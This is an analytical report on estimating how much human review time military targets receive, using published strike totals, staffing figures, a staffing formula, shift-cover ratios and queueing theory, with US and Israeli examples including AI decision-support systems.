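# Estimating human review time per target from reported strike volumes and staffing

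## What is being estimated, and why outsiders have to estimate it

Human review time per target is the working time people spend checking one candidate target before the attack. In military targeting, an armed force chooses what to attack and how. A target is a person, object or place the force is considering for attack, and it remains a candidate until someone with authority approves it. Analysts used to find candidates by hand. Several armies now also use decision-support systems, software that proposes, ranks or displays targets and leaves approval to people.

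Armies almost never publish how long they spend reviewing each target, but they do publish how many targets they have struck, and they occasionally let slip roughly how many people work on targeting. Outsiders have to use those two numbers to estimate how much attention a target could have received.

### From proposal to approval

A proposal goes through four kinds of check before an attack: intelligence validation, an estimate of civilian harm, legal advice and the commander's approval. This report counts each as a review stage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) is a detailed public guide to American practice. It is eight years old, but the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) covers the same six-phase cycle and the same checks.

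American doctrine splits intelligence validation into an optional step, "vetting", and a compulsory one, "validation". In vetting, intelligence agencies examine whether the target is what the analyst thinks it is. The Joint Chiefs advise against vetting every target, because that would strain the agencies and take their attention from the risky cases. If the agencies doubt a target, the commander still has full authority to attack it. In validation, a board or similar body confirms that the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the force's own orders on when it may use force). Only then does the target go on the joint list.

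Trained staff next estimate civilian harm by working out what a particular weapon would do to the people and buildings around the target. Planners must produce this estimate for every target they have matched with a weapon. The commander then weighs it under the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. If the expected harm exceeds a certain level, the decision passes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

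American military lawyers advise, and the commander may approve, reject or amend the list of targets. In practice, the lawyers can have more influence than this suggests. The geographer Craig Jones interviewed more than 60 legal advisers, commanders and other military staff from the United States and Israel. In *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare*, published in Articles of War, he reports that commanders often asked their lawyers "can we go ahead?", as if asking for permission. But he also describes a commander in Afghanistan who overrode a lawyer's clear objection to striking a convoy, which turned out to be carrying civilians.

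The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) divide the work differently. According to the IDF (2024, last updated October 2026), an intelligence analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. IDF procedures also require a separate proportionality assessment for each strike.

Israeli lawyers have something close to a veto over targets planned in advance. Schmitt and Merriam, in *The Tyranny of Context*, describe the process as the IDF showed it to them about a decade ago. Lawyers go through a checklist for each proposed target and mark the target "Approved", "Conditional" or "Not Approved". A conditional target might be a bridge that the air force may bomb only at night, when civilians are not using it. Commanders may not attack a "Not Approved" target.

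Sources disagree about which strikes this legal check covers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *How Israeli Lawyers Vet Bombing Targets* (2025) relays a briefing in which an Israeli military lawyer said that lawyers vet every target except when ground troops under direct attack need immediate air support. Schmitt and Merriam had found a wider exception, with lawyers generally taking no part in individual strikes by ground forces. Early in the Gaza war, Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, wrote in RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI* that lawyers must sign off on every target, even hundreds in a day. By the middle of 2024, in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, he thought it unlikely that a lawyer had rigorously examined each strike, and suggested that the advice might amount to ticking "yes" or "no". Both statements could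 be true, because a signature on every target shows that the legal review took place but not whether it took an hour or ten seconds.

### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

How long a check can take depends heavily on when the target turns up. In deliberate targeting, the force knows about the target early enough to include the attack in a plan. Dynamic targeting covers targets that appear, or become reachable, during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. The two differ only in timing, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* warns against equating deliberate with fixed targets and dynamic with mobile ones. A force can also plan an attack in advance and then hold it until the target appears.

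According to Jones, deliberate targeting takes weeks or months, and dynamic targeting takes minutes or hours. American doctrine requires the same general rigour for both, but the Joint Chiefs concede that staff may describe a dynamic target in less detail before the attack. An American special operations headquarters in Baghdad, which cleared thousands of strikes against Islamic State, gave each reviewer a table-tennis paddle, green on one side and red on the other. Once every paddle showed green, the commander authorised the strike. "Sometimes it took seconds," an official who had worked there told Jones. He may have meant only the final vote, not the time staff had already spent watching the target.

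Deliberate targets have the opposite complication, since much of their review may take place before the war starts. Israel keeps a target bank, a stock of targets that planners prepare in peacetime and add to once fighting begins. When commanders decide to strike a banked target, staff check again that its location is correct, that it is still a lawful target and that the expected civilian harm is still proportionate. The two stages of review may be years apart, and a count of wartime staff includes only the people working on the later one.

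### What the software gives the reviewer

Three systems recur in the public debate. One is Israel's Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which combines large amounts of intelligence data to point analysts to buildings and other sites that may have a military use. The IDF's procedures require the analyst to examine each suggestion independently before proposing it as a target, but media reports that Sylvia cites say Gospel produces finished target recommendations, including an estimate of likely civilian casualties.

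Lavender, also Israeli, deals with individuals. The IDF calls it a database that links existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and denies that it is a list of people eligible for attack. But *The Jerusalem Post*, relaying a *Washington Post* investigation, reports that the program scores how likely each person is to be a militant, and that a shared WhatsApp group or frequent changes of address can raise the score.

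The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir for the US military, puts many streams of data on one screen and lets staff take a target through the later steps of targeting in the same program. It identifies objects, compares possible attacks and estimates collateral damage, according to RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*. In a demonstration quoted in Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death*, the Pentagon's chief AI officer moved a detected object into the targeting process with "left click, right click, left click".

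All three systems shorten the work of gathering information, but somebody still has to judge whether the information is right. That judgement seems to matter, since Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that Gospel and Lavender might be a useful starting point if the IDF employed enough analysts to look further into every location and person the systems put forward. Outsiders cannot look up whether the IDF had enough analysts to do this.

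### Why the times are secret and the totals are not

Some of the records must exist, because American staff keep an electronic folder for each target with its intelligence, planning and legal information. A force with such folders could presumably reconstruct much of who checked what. The public can't see the folders or much of the material that explains them. The Joint Targeting School requires a Secret clearance for its ten-day introductory course, and the Air Force's public manual cites the joint targeting manual with a note that readers need a military access card to open it.

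Israel is no more open. Schmitt and Merriam interviewed senior officers there at the IDF's invitation, but the IDF would not tell them how many targeting cells a division runs or let them name the officers who give final approval for air strikes. Two weeks into the Gaza war, Merriam wrote in Articles of War's *Inside IDF Targeting* (2023) that he had no inside information on how the IDF was carrying out its current strikes. The IDF had still not allowed outsiders access to its systems when Sylvia (2025) wrote about them.

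Official statements tend to describe who decides but omit how long the decision takes. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, confirmed in March 2026 that his forces were using AI tools in the war with Iran and insisted that humans always make the final decision, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. The IDF's long account of its procedures contains no review times. RUSI's analysts could only conclude that the degree of human oversight in the Iran war "remains unclear".

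Strike totals, by contrast, are easy to find. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, opens with the more than 1,000 targets that the United States struck in the first 24 hours of its strikes on Iran. A military can publish a large total to show its power, and doing so probably reveals little to the enemy. As a result, the debate is mostly in terms of targets per day. Critics at a September 2026 hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They may well be right, but establishing that requires a count of the people authenticating targets as well as a count of the targets.

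Some staffing figures are published, but they are usually hard to use. Sylvia describes Israel's targeting directorate as "hundreds of soldiers and analysts" but does not say how many review targets or how many are on shift at one time. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that more than 100,000 personnel use Maven. That figure counts everyone who uses the software, so it can't be treated as the number of target reviewers.

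### The basic division

Suppose both numbers were known for an invented force that strikes 480 targets a day. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the force strikes one target every three minutes on average. The strike interval is this average time between one struck target and the next across the whole force.

Suppose 60 people are reviewing targets at every hour of the day and night. Together they work 86,400 minutes a day, or 180 minutes for each target struck. Those 180 person-minutes are the total working time that all the reviewers together could give one target. Mistaking the three-minute interval between strikes for the time spent reviewing each target is probably the most common error in public discussion of the subject.

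The mistake is easy to make because the same 180 person-minutes can look very different from the target's side:

| How the 60 reviewers work | Targets under review at once | Time each target spends under review | Person-minutes per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person handles a target alone | 60 | 180 minutes | 180 |
| Teams of four | 15 | 45 minutes | 180 |
| All 60 examine one target together | 1 | 3 minutes | 180 |

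The third column assumes that no target waits in a queue, but real targets do, and the time from proposal to approval includes that wait. A target approved after two days may have been reviewed for all of that time or for only twenty minutes.

The strike interval itself limits review time in one situation, when every target must pass through a single person. For example, if one commander is on duty at any given time and must approve all 480 targets, each target gets at most three minutes of the commander's time. If six of the 60 reviewers are lawyers, legal advice can take up at most 18 person-minutes per target. A force can therefore have plenty of review time overall but very little at the stage that matters most. The public figures seldom show how staff are spread across the stages.

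The example also overstates the review time per target, because it assumes that reviewers work every minute of their shifts and spend no time on candidates they reject. A real estimate has to correct for both assumptions.

Even if the figure of 180 person-minutes were exactly right, it would be an average, and the split between deliberate and dynamic targeting gives good reason to expect review times to vary widely around it. If half of the 480 targets were planned and received 350 person-minutes each, while the other half appeared during the day and received ten each, the average would still be 180, but no target would have received close to three hours of review. An average built from public figures is therefore not enough on its own to establish how much review any one target received.

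The average can at least rule out some claims. If this force announced that its staff spent four hours of work on every target it struck that day, the claim would be false, because 60 people do not have that many hours between them. But the average could not show whether a former officer was telling the truth if he said he had approved targets in 20 seconds each.

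## Counting targets: what published strike figures include

The hypothetical force above struck 480 targets a day, which gave 180 minutes per target. If the 480 had been strikes or bombs, the same division would have given 180 minutes per strike or per bomb. Armies publish all three figures, and it is easy to divide by the wrong one.

Airwars, a London-based group that monitors civilian harm, warns in *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) that one strike often involves several munitions and that several strikes may hit one target. There is no standard ratio between munitions, strikes and targets, and no common rule for which of these figures militaries should release.

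### What each unit counts

The number of candidate targets is the closest measure of the reviewers' workload. Reviewers reject some candidates and approve the rest, and the military then attacks some of the approved targets. Militaries rarely publish how many candidates they examined or how many they approved.

Most published figures count only from the attack onward. In counts of targets struck, a "target" can be as small as a fighting position, which may be little more than a trench. Pellerin (2015) reported a tally of 5,314 targets in *Central Command Updates Iraq-Syria Target Counts*, including 736 buildings, 73 tanks, 282 Humvees and more than 1,000 fighting positions.

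A strike is an attack as the reporting force chooses to count it, and it may cover several targets. An engagement is roughly one attack within a strike. Munitions are the individual bombs, missiles and shells, and the place where each one lands is its point of impact. Four bombs sent at the four corners of one building count as one target, four munitions and four points of impact.

Air forces also count sorties. A sortie is one flight by one aircraft, and a "strike sortie" is a flight that sets out to attack something, though it may return without releasing a weapon. The table of air campaigns in *Comparing the Islamic State Air War with History* (Zenko, 2015) lists 9,700 strike sorties but only 7,642 weapons for the 2011 war in Libya, so at least 2,000 of those flights released nothing.

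Sorties and strikes are easy to confuse. Lippert, in *Precision-Guided Diminishing Returns*, gives 16,806 strikes on Islamic State over 857 days, or about 20 a day. A few lines later he works out how many sorties released weapons, calls those sorties strikes, and arrives at nearly 40 a day. Using the higher figure would halve the estimated review time per target.

### The coalition's definition of a strike

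The American-led coalition that began bombing Islamic State in August 2014 reported its strikes almost daily and defined the term. *Military Strikes Continue Against ISIS Terrorists in Syria, Iraq*, published by the U.S. Department of Defense in June 2017, defines a strike as "one or more kinetic engagements that occur in roughly the same geographic location" and that produce a single or cumulative effect. ("Kinetic" here means using force.) A single strike can therefore be one aircraft dropping one bomb on a lone vehicle or several aircraft dropping dozens of weapons on a compound of buildings and weapon systems.

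The count covered jets, bombers, helicopters, drones and rocket artillery, along with some tactical artillery when it fired on planned targets. It excluded artillery shooting back at enemy guns or supporting troops on the move. The definition in CJTF-OIR's *January 19* (2018), a release from the task force that ran the campaign, includes tactical artillery without that limit and no longer includes the sentence about exclusions. Officials may have changed what they counted or only how they described it, so a total that spans both years could mix two definitions.

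Some strikes in the count hardly involved a target. The U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S., Coalition Continue Strikes Against ISIS in Syria, Iraq* lists one strike that lit up an area and another that destroyed the coalition's own faulty equipment.

The size of a strike also varied widely. On one day in June 2017, the coalition conducted 21 strikes with 28 engagements in Syria and seven strikes with 39 engagements in Iraq. A month later, according to Iraq Business News' *Inherent Resolve Strikes Target ISIS in Syria, Iraq*, a single strike near Mosul destroyed 28 fighting positions, 11 machine guns, a bomb and a bomb-making facility. Outsiders cannot tell whether staff reviewed these as one target or about forty. It might have helped to know how many munitions the coalition used in each strike and where they landed, but the coalition did not report this.

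American commands did not agree on what counted as a strike. Wilson Center's *Airstrike Trends* (2016), which draws on Defense Department data, gives 359 coalition strikes in all of Syria in July 2016, about the same number in June, and 273 in August. That makes roughly 1,000 strikes over the three months in which coalition-backed forces fought for the town of Manbij. But AFCENT's *Airpower Summary* (2016), from the American air command for the region, gives more than 2,565 airstrikes for the Manbij campaign alone. AFCENT must have been counting a smaller unit, perhaps each engagement or each aircraft's attack.

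Middle East Eye's *Civilian deaths from US-led bombings against IS double in year* reported that Airwars put the coalition's total that summer at more than 14,300 strikes. Airwars used yet another definition, which described a strike as any raid that drops at least one munition. The total is so close to the official one that Airwars was probably repeating the coalition's count under a looser definition.

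### Converting one count into another

The coalition's totals allow some rough conversions. None of the ratios below is official, and each comes from dividing one published total by another.

| Period | Strikes | Other count | Per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2014 to 17 March 2015 | 2,893 | 5,314 targets | 1.8 targets |
| August 2014 to July 2016 | 14,093 | 26,374 targets | 1.9 targets |
| August 2014 to August 2017 | 26,026 | 53,948 engagements | 2.1 engagements |
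| July 2016 only | 690 | 2,439 munitions | 3.5 munitions |
| 2018 and 2019 | 5,980 | 13,442 munitions | 2.2 munitions |
| Whole campaign, rounded | 35,000 | 112,000 munitions | 3.2 munitions |

The ratio of about two targets per strike seems fairly reliable. Pellerin's two totals end on the same day. The totals for July 2016 are Pentagon figures relayed by Iraqi News, and their end dates may differ by some weeks. The coalition was conducting about 690 strikes a month, so a one-month mismatch would only move the ratio to 1.8 or 2.0. Lippert's totals for December 2016, 16,806 strikes and over 32,000 targets, also give 1.9.

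The engagement totals are from CJTF-OIR (2017), and they show how a cumulative ratio can hide a change. In its next monthly release CJTF-OIR had added 1,540 strikes and 2,151 engagements, only 1.4 engagements per strike. (That release dates the start of the campaign a month later, probably by mistake, so the subtraction is approximate.)

Munitions are harder to convert. The figure of about three per strike for the whole campaign combines a strike count from the task force with a weapons count from AFCENT, and the two cover different attacks. The task force included some artillery, while AFCENT counted only weapons released by aircraft, so the ratio is probably too low for air strikes. The ratio also varied considerably over time, as the rows for July 2016 and for 2018 and 2019 show. The later row counts strikes conducted after the 28,783 that CJTF-OIR had counted by December 2017. AFCENT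 stopped releasing its statistics after February 2020, according to Air Force Times' *US, coalition airstrikes in CENTCOM region plummet amid withdrawal plans*, but Air Force slides described by Air & Space Forces Magazine extend the weapons totals to 2021.

Dividing AFCENT's weapons totals by its sorties with a weapon released overstates the number of weapons per flight. As Air & Space Forces Magazine explains, the weapons totals include weapons released by drones, while the sortie count covers only crewed aircraft.

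The estimated review time depends on whether strikes, targets or munitions are counted. If ten people had been reviewing the coalition's attacks at every hour of July 2016, they would have had about 446,000 minutes in total. That is nearly 11 hours per strike, just under six hours per target (at 1.9 targets per strike) or three hours per munition.

The coalition's ratios do not apply to other wars. In the first days of the 2026 war on Iran, Israel said it had carried out 2,500 strikes and dropped more than 5,000 bombs, and Airwars estimated that Israel had hit about 2,000 targets. That is about 0.8 targets per strike, compared with the coalition's 1.9. Multiplying Israel's strikes by 1.9 would give about 4,750 targets, more than double Airwars' estimate, and would cut the estimated review time per target by more than half.

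### How Airwars compares campaigns

Airwars uses targets struck as its common unit and divides the totals that militaries announce by the number of days. Where a military has published too little, Airwars makes an assumption. For Iran, the United States announced more than 2,000 targets in four days. Israel announced 500 on the first day and only partial figures afterwards, so Airwars assumed that Israel had continued to strike 500 a day because its rate of fire had stayed roughly constant. The combined estimate is 1,000 targets a day.

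The same method gives 478 targets a day for the start of the Gaza war, 75 for Israel's war with Iran in June 2025 and a little under 20 for the American campaign in Yemen that year. The averages also depend on how the days are counted. Airwars divides the Gaza total announced on 1 November by 23 days, but 1 November was the 26th day counting from 7 October. Dividing by 26 would lower the average to about 420.

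One Airwars comparison looks less reliable. Airwars reports that the United States and Israel hit more targets in Iran in 100 hours (about 4,000) than the coalition hit in its first six months (just over 3,000). But Pellerin's official tally had reached 5,314 after a little over seven months, which at an even pace would mean about 4,400 targets by the six-month mark. The pace was probably not even, so Airwars could still be right, but the margin is much narrower than its figures suggest.

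Airwars has only a munitions count for the height of the coalition's campaign, 500 in a single day, which can't be compared directly with a count of targets. At the campaign's average ratios, 500 munitions would correspond to about 160 strikes and 300 targets, but averages are a poor guide to a peak day.

These errors do little to weaken Airwars' main finding, because the gap between 1,000 targets a day and 20 is too large for them to explain. They matter more when estimating review time, because any error in the target count directly changes the result.

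### What pushes the estimate up or down

Even a count in the right unit can mislead, though usually in a predictable direction.

Averaging over a whole campaign overstates the review time for most targets, because busy days contain more of the targets. Israel had announced strikes on 12,500 targets in Lebanon by the ceasefire in late 2024, two months after it escalated its bombing. That averages about 200 a day, but the first day of the escalation had 1,600. If the number of reviewers stayed the same, each target struck that day could have had only an eighth of the average review time.

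Daily announcements can also omit strikes that are reported later. The coalition's June 2017 release listed 28 strikes for the previous day and added 13 from the day before that, which had closed too late for the earlier release. An outsider who counted only the headline figures would miss the late additions and overestimate the time per strike.

Using a peak day as if it were typical has the opposite effect. Within a week of those 1,600 targets, Israel's daily figure had fallen to 280. The opening day of a war is a particularly bad sample because many of its targets are likely to come from a target bank. A calculation based on wartime hours leaves out the earlier checks on those targets, so it makes total review time look too short. The size of this error depends on the share of planned targets, which matters a great deal for Iran in 2026.

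Repeat attacks also make the estimated review time per target too short if the force counts a target again each time it hits it. Roads are obvious candidates for repeat attacks, since the enemy can fill in the craters. Air University's *Military Strikes Continue Against ISIL in Syria, Iraq* reports that three strikes near Mosul damaged 32 supply routes, but it does not indicate how many of them the coalition had damaged before.

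Lippert gives an older example of a doubtful tally, from the American bombing of the Ho Chi Minh Trail. During one phase, the United States reported 4,700 trucks destroyed, though its own intelligence estimated that the North Vietnamese had about 3,500 in the area. Lippert acknowledges that replacements might explain the difference. Double counting or mistaken claims could also explain it.

A repeat attack takes some of the reviewers' time if staff check the target again, as Israeli staff do with banked targets. Estimates of the time spent on these checks should therefore count each attack, even one on an old target.

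Targets called in by ground troops can make the estimated review time too short or too long. In July 2015 Defense Secretary Ashton Carter described strikes in Syria "with local forces nominating targets, we then validate those targets", according to Zenko. If officers near the front validate such targets, and the outsider has counted only staff at headquarters, including the targets makes the estimate for headquarters too short. The coalition's strike count, however, left out artillery supporting troops on the move. If the same staff cleared some of that fire, they had less time for each attack than the strike total suggests.

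Rejected candidates always make the estimate too high, because reviewers spend time on them but they never appear in a strike total. Suppose the invented force had rejected one candidate for every two it approved and struck. Its reviewers would have examined 720 candidates for the 480 targets it struck, and the estimated time for each review would fall from 180 minutes to 120. Approved targets that the force never attacks also make the estimate too high.

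Finally, governments often have a reason to announce large numbers, and an inflated target count makes the review time per target look shorter than it was. In 2015 Zenko was answering a common complaint that the coalition was dropping too few bombs, and a government facing that complaint has an incentive to count every Humvee. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth boasted that the campaign in Iran was "accelerating, not decelerating".

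A large count can also make a campaign look more careful. CJTF-OIR published the share of engagements that had led to a credible report of civilian casualties, which was 0.33 per cent by August 2017. The same 178 reports come to 0.68 per cent of strikes. This difference is a good reason to check the unit before using an official rate, though it isn't evidence that anybody falsified the totals.

### Choosing the right count

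Review time per target can be estimated by dividing the working time at a review stage by the number of items that reach that stage, including those the reviewers reject. Armies seldom publish that number, so outsiders usually have to use the closest published figure and state whether it is likely to be too high or too low.

| Review stage | Count to divide by | Nearest published figure | Likely error |
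|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence validation | Candidate targets examined | Targets struck | Too much time, because it omits rejected candidates |
| Estimate of civilian harm | Targets that planners matched with a weapon | Targets struck | Too much time, because it omits planned attacks that never happened |
| Legal advice | Targets sent to a lawyer | Targets struck, without those exempt from legal review | Too much time if lawyers reject many |
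| Commander's approval | Decisions to approve or refuse | Strikes | Too much time if the commander refuses many |

The errors in the last column apply when the published figure counts targets the way reviewers do. If a force lists 28 fighting positions separately but its staff checked them as one group, dividing by targets struck could underestimate the review time per target instead.

Strikes are a suitable unit for counting the commander's approvals because an attack on a whole compound probably needs one decision, however many vehicles and buildings are inside it. At the Baghdad headquarters where reviewers voted with table-tennis paddles, the right count would be the number of votes, including those in which someone held up a red paddle. The number of strikes the headquarters cleared would be a little too low. The number of targets struck would probably be too high by a factor of nearly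 two, which would make the estimated time per vote about half as long as it could have been.

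## The calculation and its margin of error

After choosing what to count, an outsider needs the other number in the division, which is working time. Published staffing figures omit most of what determines it, including the length of shifts and what else people do during them. Each gap needs an assumption, and giving each assumption its own variable makes it easier to see how much it matters.

### The formula

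Airwars and most other outsiders stop at targets per day. The formula below goes further, and it comes from no army or monitoring group:

minutes per reviewer per item = (N × s × h × f × 60) ÷ (A × k)

The first bracket is the total time that reviewers spend reviewing in a day. A is the number of items they review in that day, where an item is whatever they examine as a single case, usually one candidate target. Outsiders usually have to derive A from the number of targets struck:

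A = S × (1 − p) ÷ a

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for an invented force |
|---|---|---|
| N | People assigned to targeting | 200 |
| s | Share of them who review targets | 0.5 |
| h | Hours each reviewer is on duty per day | 12 |
| f | Share of those hours spent reviewing | 0.5 |
| k | Reviewers per item | 2 |
| S | Targets struck per day | 300 |
| p | Share of struck targets that staff reviewed earlier, for example before the war | 0 |
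| a | Approval rate | 0.5 |

The pace of 300 targets a day is realistic. After three weeks of the 2026 campaign against Iran, American forces were striking 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures reported by Al-Monitor (2026). The other values are guesses chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

Half of the 200 staff review targets. Each of these 100 reviewers is on duty for 12 hours a day and reviews for six of them, so they supply 600 person-hours a day, or 36,000 person-minutes. They approve half of the candidates they examine, so they must have examined 600 to produce 300 targets. That leaves 60 person-minutes per candidate, or 30 minutes for each of two reviewers.

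This figure is the time available per candidate, and reviewers may have used less. The time available per target struck is higher, at 120 person-minutes, but half of that was available for reviewing candidates that were never struck.

The formula also treats a rejection as taking as long as an approval, which is doubtful because some candidates are obviously wrong. If reviewers rejected the 300 bad candidates after ten person-minutes each, they would have had 110 person-minutes for each approved target. If they rejected candidates only after a long search for confirmation, they would have had less than 60 person-minutes for each approved target.

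The share of targets reviewed earlier, p, needs the most caution. If half of the 300 targets had come from a target bank with their checks complete, the reviewers would have only 300 candidates to examine and could spend two hours on each. At a share of 90 per cent, the formula gives ten hours for each candidate. This is implausible, because reviewers with few new targets that day would spend some of their time on other work, such as re-checking the banked targets. The formula leaves out that work because it counts banked targets as already reviewed.

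Military planners do a similar calculation in reverse. To find how many staff a job needs, the U.S. Air Force's *Manpower and Organization* (2023) divides the hours of work the job requires by the hours a month that an average person is available for it, after leave, medical care, training and other duties. An outsider knows the approximate number of staff and has to work back to the hours.

### Shift cover

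Targeting in a war goes on around the clock, so reviewers work in shifts. If a force has 100 reviewers and each works 12 hours in every 24, an average of 50 are on duty at any given moment. Of those, 25 are reviewing and the other 25 are in briefings, eating or waiting for something to review.

Filling each seat therefore takes two people, which is about the minimum because it assumes that everybody works 84 hours a week and nobody is ever ill. The Air Force plans on a 60-hour week for sustained wartime operations. That averages about 8.6 hours a day, so each seat would need 2.8 people.

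Peacetime ratios are much higher. The U.S. Air Force's *Manpower and Organization Standard Work Processes and Procedures* (2024) gives the example of a security post that needs two guards at all hours, which requires 12.886 people, or 6.4 per seat. Some of that staffing is needed because the guards are armed. They spend 40 minutes per shift on tasks such as collecting and returning weapons, and lose more hours each month to qualification training and the rules on carrying arms. A targeting office would not need most of this time. Recalculating the example without any of it gives about five people per seat.

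| Working pattern | People per seat | Seats that 100 reviewers can fill | Person-minutes per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours every day | 2 | 50 | 60 |
| 60-hour week | 2.8 | 36 | 43 |
| Security post without the extra duties | about 5 | 20 | 24 |
| Security post in full | 6.4 | 16 | 19 |

Only the 60-hour week and the 12.886 people are official figures; the other figures in the table are calculated. The top row may be right for the first days of a war and the second row for a long campaign. An official ratio for a wartime targeting office would be better, but according to the Air Force's manual, there are "no traditional means of calculating wartime manpower requirements".

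Misreading shift cover can also make the estimate too low. If a source reports 50 people on shift, that figure already excludes staff who are off duty, so the calculation should use 24 hours for h. An outsider who treats the 50 as the whole staff and uses a 12-hour day will wrongly halve the estimate.

The share of duty hours spent reviewing is harder to estimate. The manual's tables for measured tasks allow 30 minutes of personal time in an eight-hour day. They add 8 per cent for work that requires deep concentration or discretion, 1 per cent for constant sitting and 2 per cent for delays in closely coordinated work. These allowances total about 17 per cent of the day, so even a reviewer with no meetings and a constant supply of candidates would review for about 83 per cent of a shift.

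Most reviewers won't have a constant supply of targets. The manual uses "standby" for hours when a post must be staffed but has no productive work, and suggests moving work that can wait into those quiet hours. Staff can do this with deliberate targets but not with a vehicle that has just appeared on a road, so an office that handles mostly dynamic targets will probably have more idle hours at night and less time per target during busy periods. The invented case uses 0.5, which is a guess somewhere in the middle.

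### Why the narrowest stage matters most

The 60 person-minutes cover every review stage, but staff cannot move freely between stages. An intelligence analyst, for example, can't give legal advice. If six of the 100 reviewers are lawyers and work the same hours as everyone else, they have a combined 36 hours, or 2,160 minutes, a day for reviewing.

| What the lawyers see | Items per day | Lawyer's minutes per item |
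|---|---|---|
| Every candidate | 600 | 3.6 |
| Only candidates that the other stages have approved | 300 | 7.2 |
| A fifth of those approved | 60 | 36 |

The lawyers' time per target changes by a factor of ten depending on which targets they are sent, so it matters a great deal that sources disagree about which Israeli strikes receive legal review. A force could truthfully report that its lawyers spend over half an hour on each target they examine, even if four-fifths of its targets never reach them.

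A problem with legal review would barely change the overall average. The six lawyers supply only 6 per cent of the review time, so if the force abolished legal advice, the average would fall from 60 person-minutes to about 56.

Small groups also have the most difficulty covering every shift. Six lawyers working 12-hour shifts every day would have three on duty at a time, or only about two if they worked 60-hour weeks. At the security post's ratio of 6.4 people per seat, six lawyers could not keep one seat filled around the clock.

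The commander may have even less time per target. If only one officer at a time can approve targets, and approvals take up half of the day, each of 300 decisions gets 2.4 minutes. If the staff bring the commander all 600 candidates, each gets 72 seconds. A force with several headquarters that can approve their own targets would have more time for each decision, so it would help to know how many targeting cells an Israeli division runs.

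The same constraint appears in research on other kinds of review. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, considers patent offices, courts and academic journals that receive growing numbers of AI-written submissions. Substantive review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of submissions, L is the time that one proper review takes and C is the reviewers' total time. Naito describes this as an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions, but the arithmetic carries over to the six lawyers. If a proper legal check takes ten minutes, 600 candidates need 6,000 minutes and the lawyers have 2,160, or 36 per cent of what they need. They can check about a third of the candidates properly, or all of them badly.

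At ten minutes per candidate, the lawyers can clear 216 a day, so hiring more analysts would only lengthen the queue for legal review. To shorten it, the force would have to find more lawyers, send them fewer candidates or accept a quicker check.

Naito's paper concerns patent offices, which cannot control how many applications the public files. That condition does not hold for an army, because a commander whose reviewers have fallen behind can slow the pace of strikes or tell staff to put forward fewer of the software's suggestions.

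### Working time and waiting time

When officials state how long a target takes to get approved, they are giving the elapsed time, waiting included. Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, helps to separate the waiting from the work:

items in process = arrival rate × average elapsed time

If 600 candidates arrive each day and each takes two days to reach a decision, an average of 1,200 are in process. Little's law also applies to any part of the process, including active review. Candidates arrive at a rate of 25 an hour. If two reviewers each spend 30 minutes on a candidate, one after the other, each candidate is under active review for one hour, so on average 25 are being reviewed at any moment and the other 1,175 are waiting.

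Each candidate in this example spends 48 hours in the process but receives only one hour of work. An officer could truthfully say that approval takes two days, but a listener who took this to mean two days of scrutiny would overestimate the work by a factor of 48.

Little's law holds regardless of the order in which staff review candidates or how much review times vary. It requires a roughly steady process, with as many candidates leaving as arriving over the period. If a backlog is growing, as it may be in the first days of a war, the law can give a misleading answer.

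Researchers who can log review time directly don't need to estimate it. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) reports the logged time that people spent deciding which of 1,131 academic records to include in a literature review. A single reviewer took 1,176 minutes, or 1.04 minutes per record. A team took 1,628 minutes in total, or 1.44 per record. According to the study, this sum is not the same as calendar time. Four people sharing those 1,628 minutes equally could finish in a day, or in about seven weeks if each worked an hour a week, and the person-minutes per record would be the same in both cases.

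Average waiting times can also rise even when the average task takes less time. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team that handles randomly arriving tasks either by hand or by checking an AI system's output. AI help can reduce the average human time per task, but undetected errors return later as rework, so a few tasks take very long. In the model, these long tasks can delay the tasks behind them enough to raise the average wait. This is a mathematical result that nobody has tested on a targeting staff, but the same thing could plausibly happen there.

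Queues also grow steeply as staff get busier. In a standard approximation for a single reviewer, the average wait is proportional to the share of time the reviewer is busy divided by the share of time the reviewer is free. That ratio is 4 for someone who is busy 80 per cent of the time and 19 for someone who is busy 95 per cent of the time, so the wait becomes nearly five times as long with no change in the work on each item. A long elapsed time is therefore poor evidence of a careful review, since overloaded reviewers could also cause it.

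### How wrong the answer could be

The 60 person-minutes in the invented case look precise only because the inputs are invented. A real outsider would be unsure of nearly all of them. They can be grouped into three uncertain quantities:

- The number of staff, put at 200, could be wrong by a factor of three either way, so the truth lies between 67 and 600.
- The time that each member of staff spends reviewing, averaged over everyone assigned, could also be wrong by a factor of three. The invented case has three hours a day (0.5 × 12 × 0.5), so the range is one to nine hours.
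- The number of items, put at 600, could be wrong by a factor of two, which gives 300 to 1,200.

These ranges are not especially pessimistic. Sylvia's "hundreds of soldiers and analysts" in Israel's targeting directorate could mean 200 or 900.

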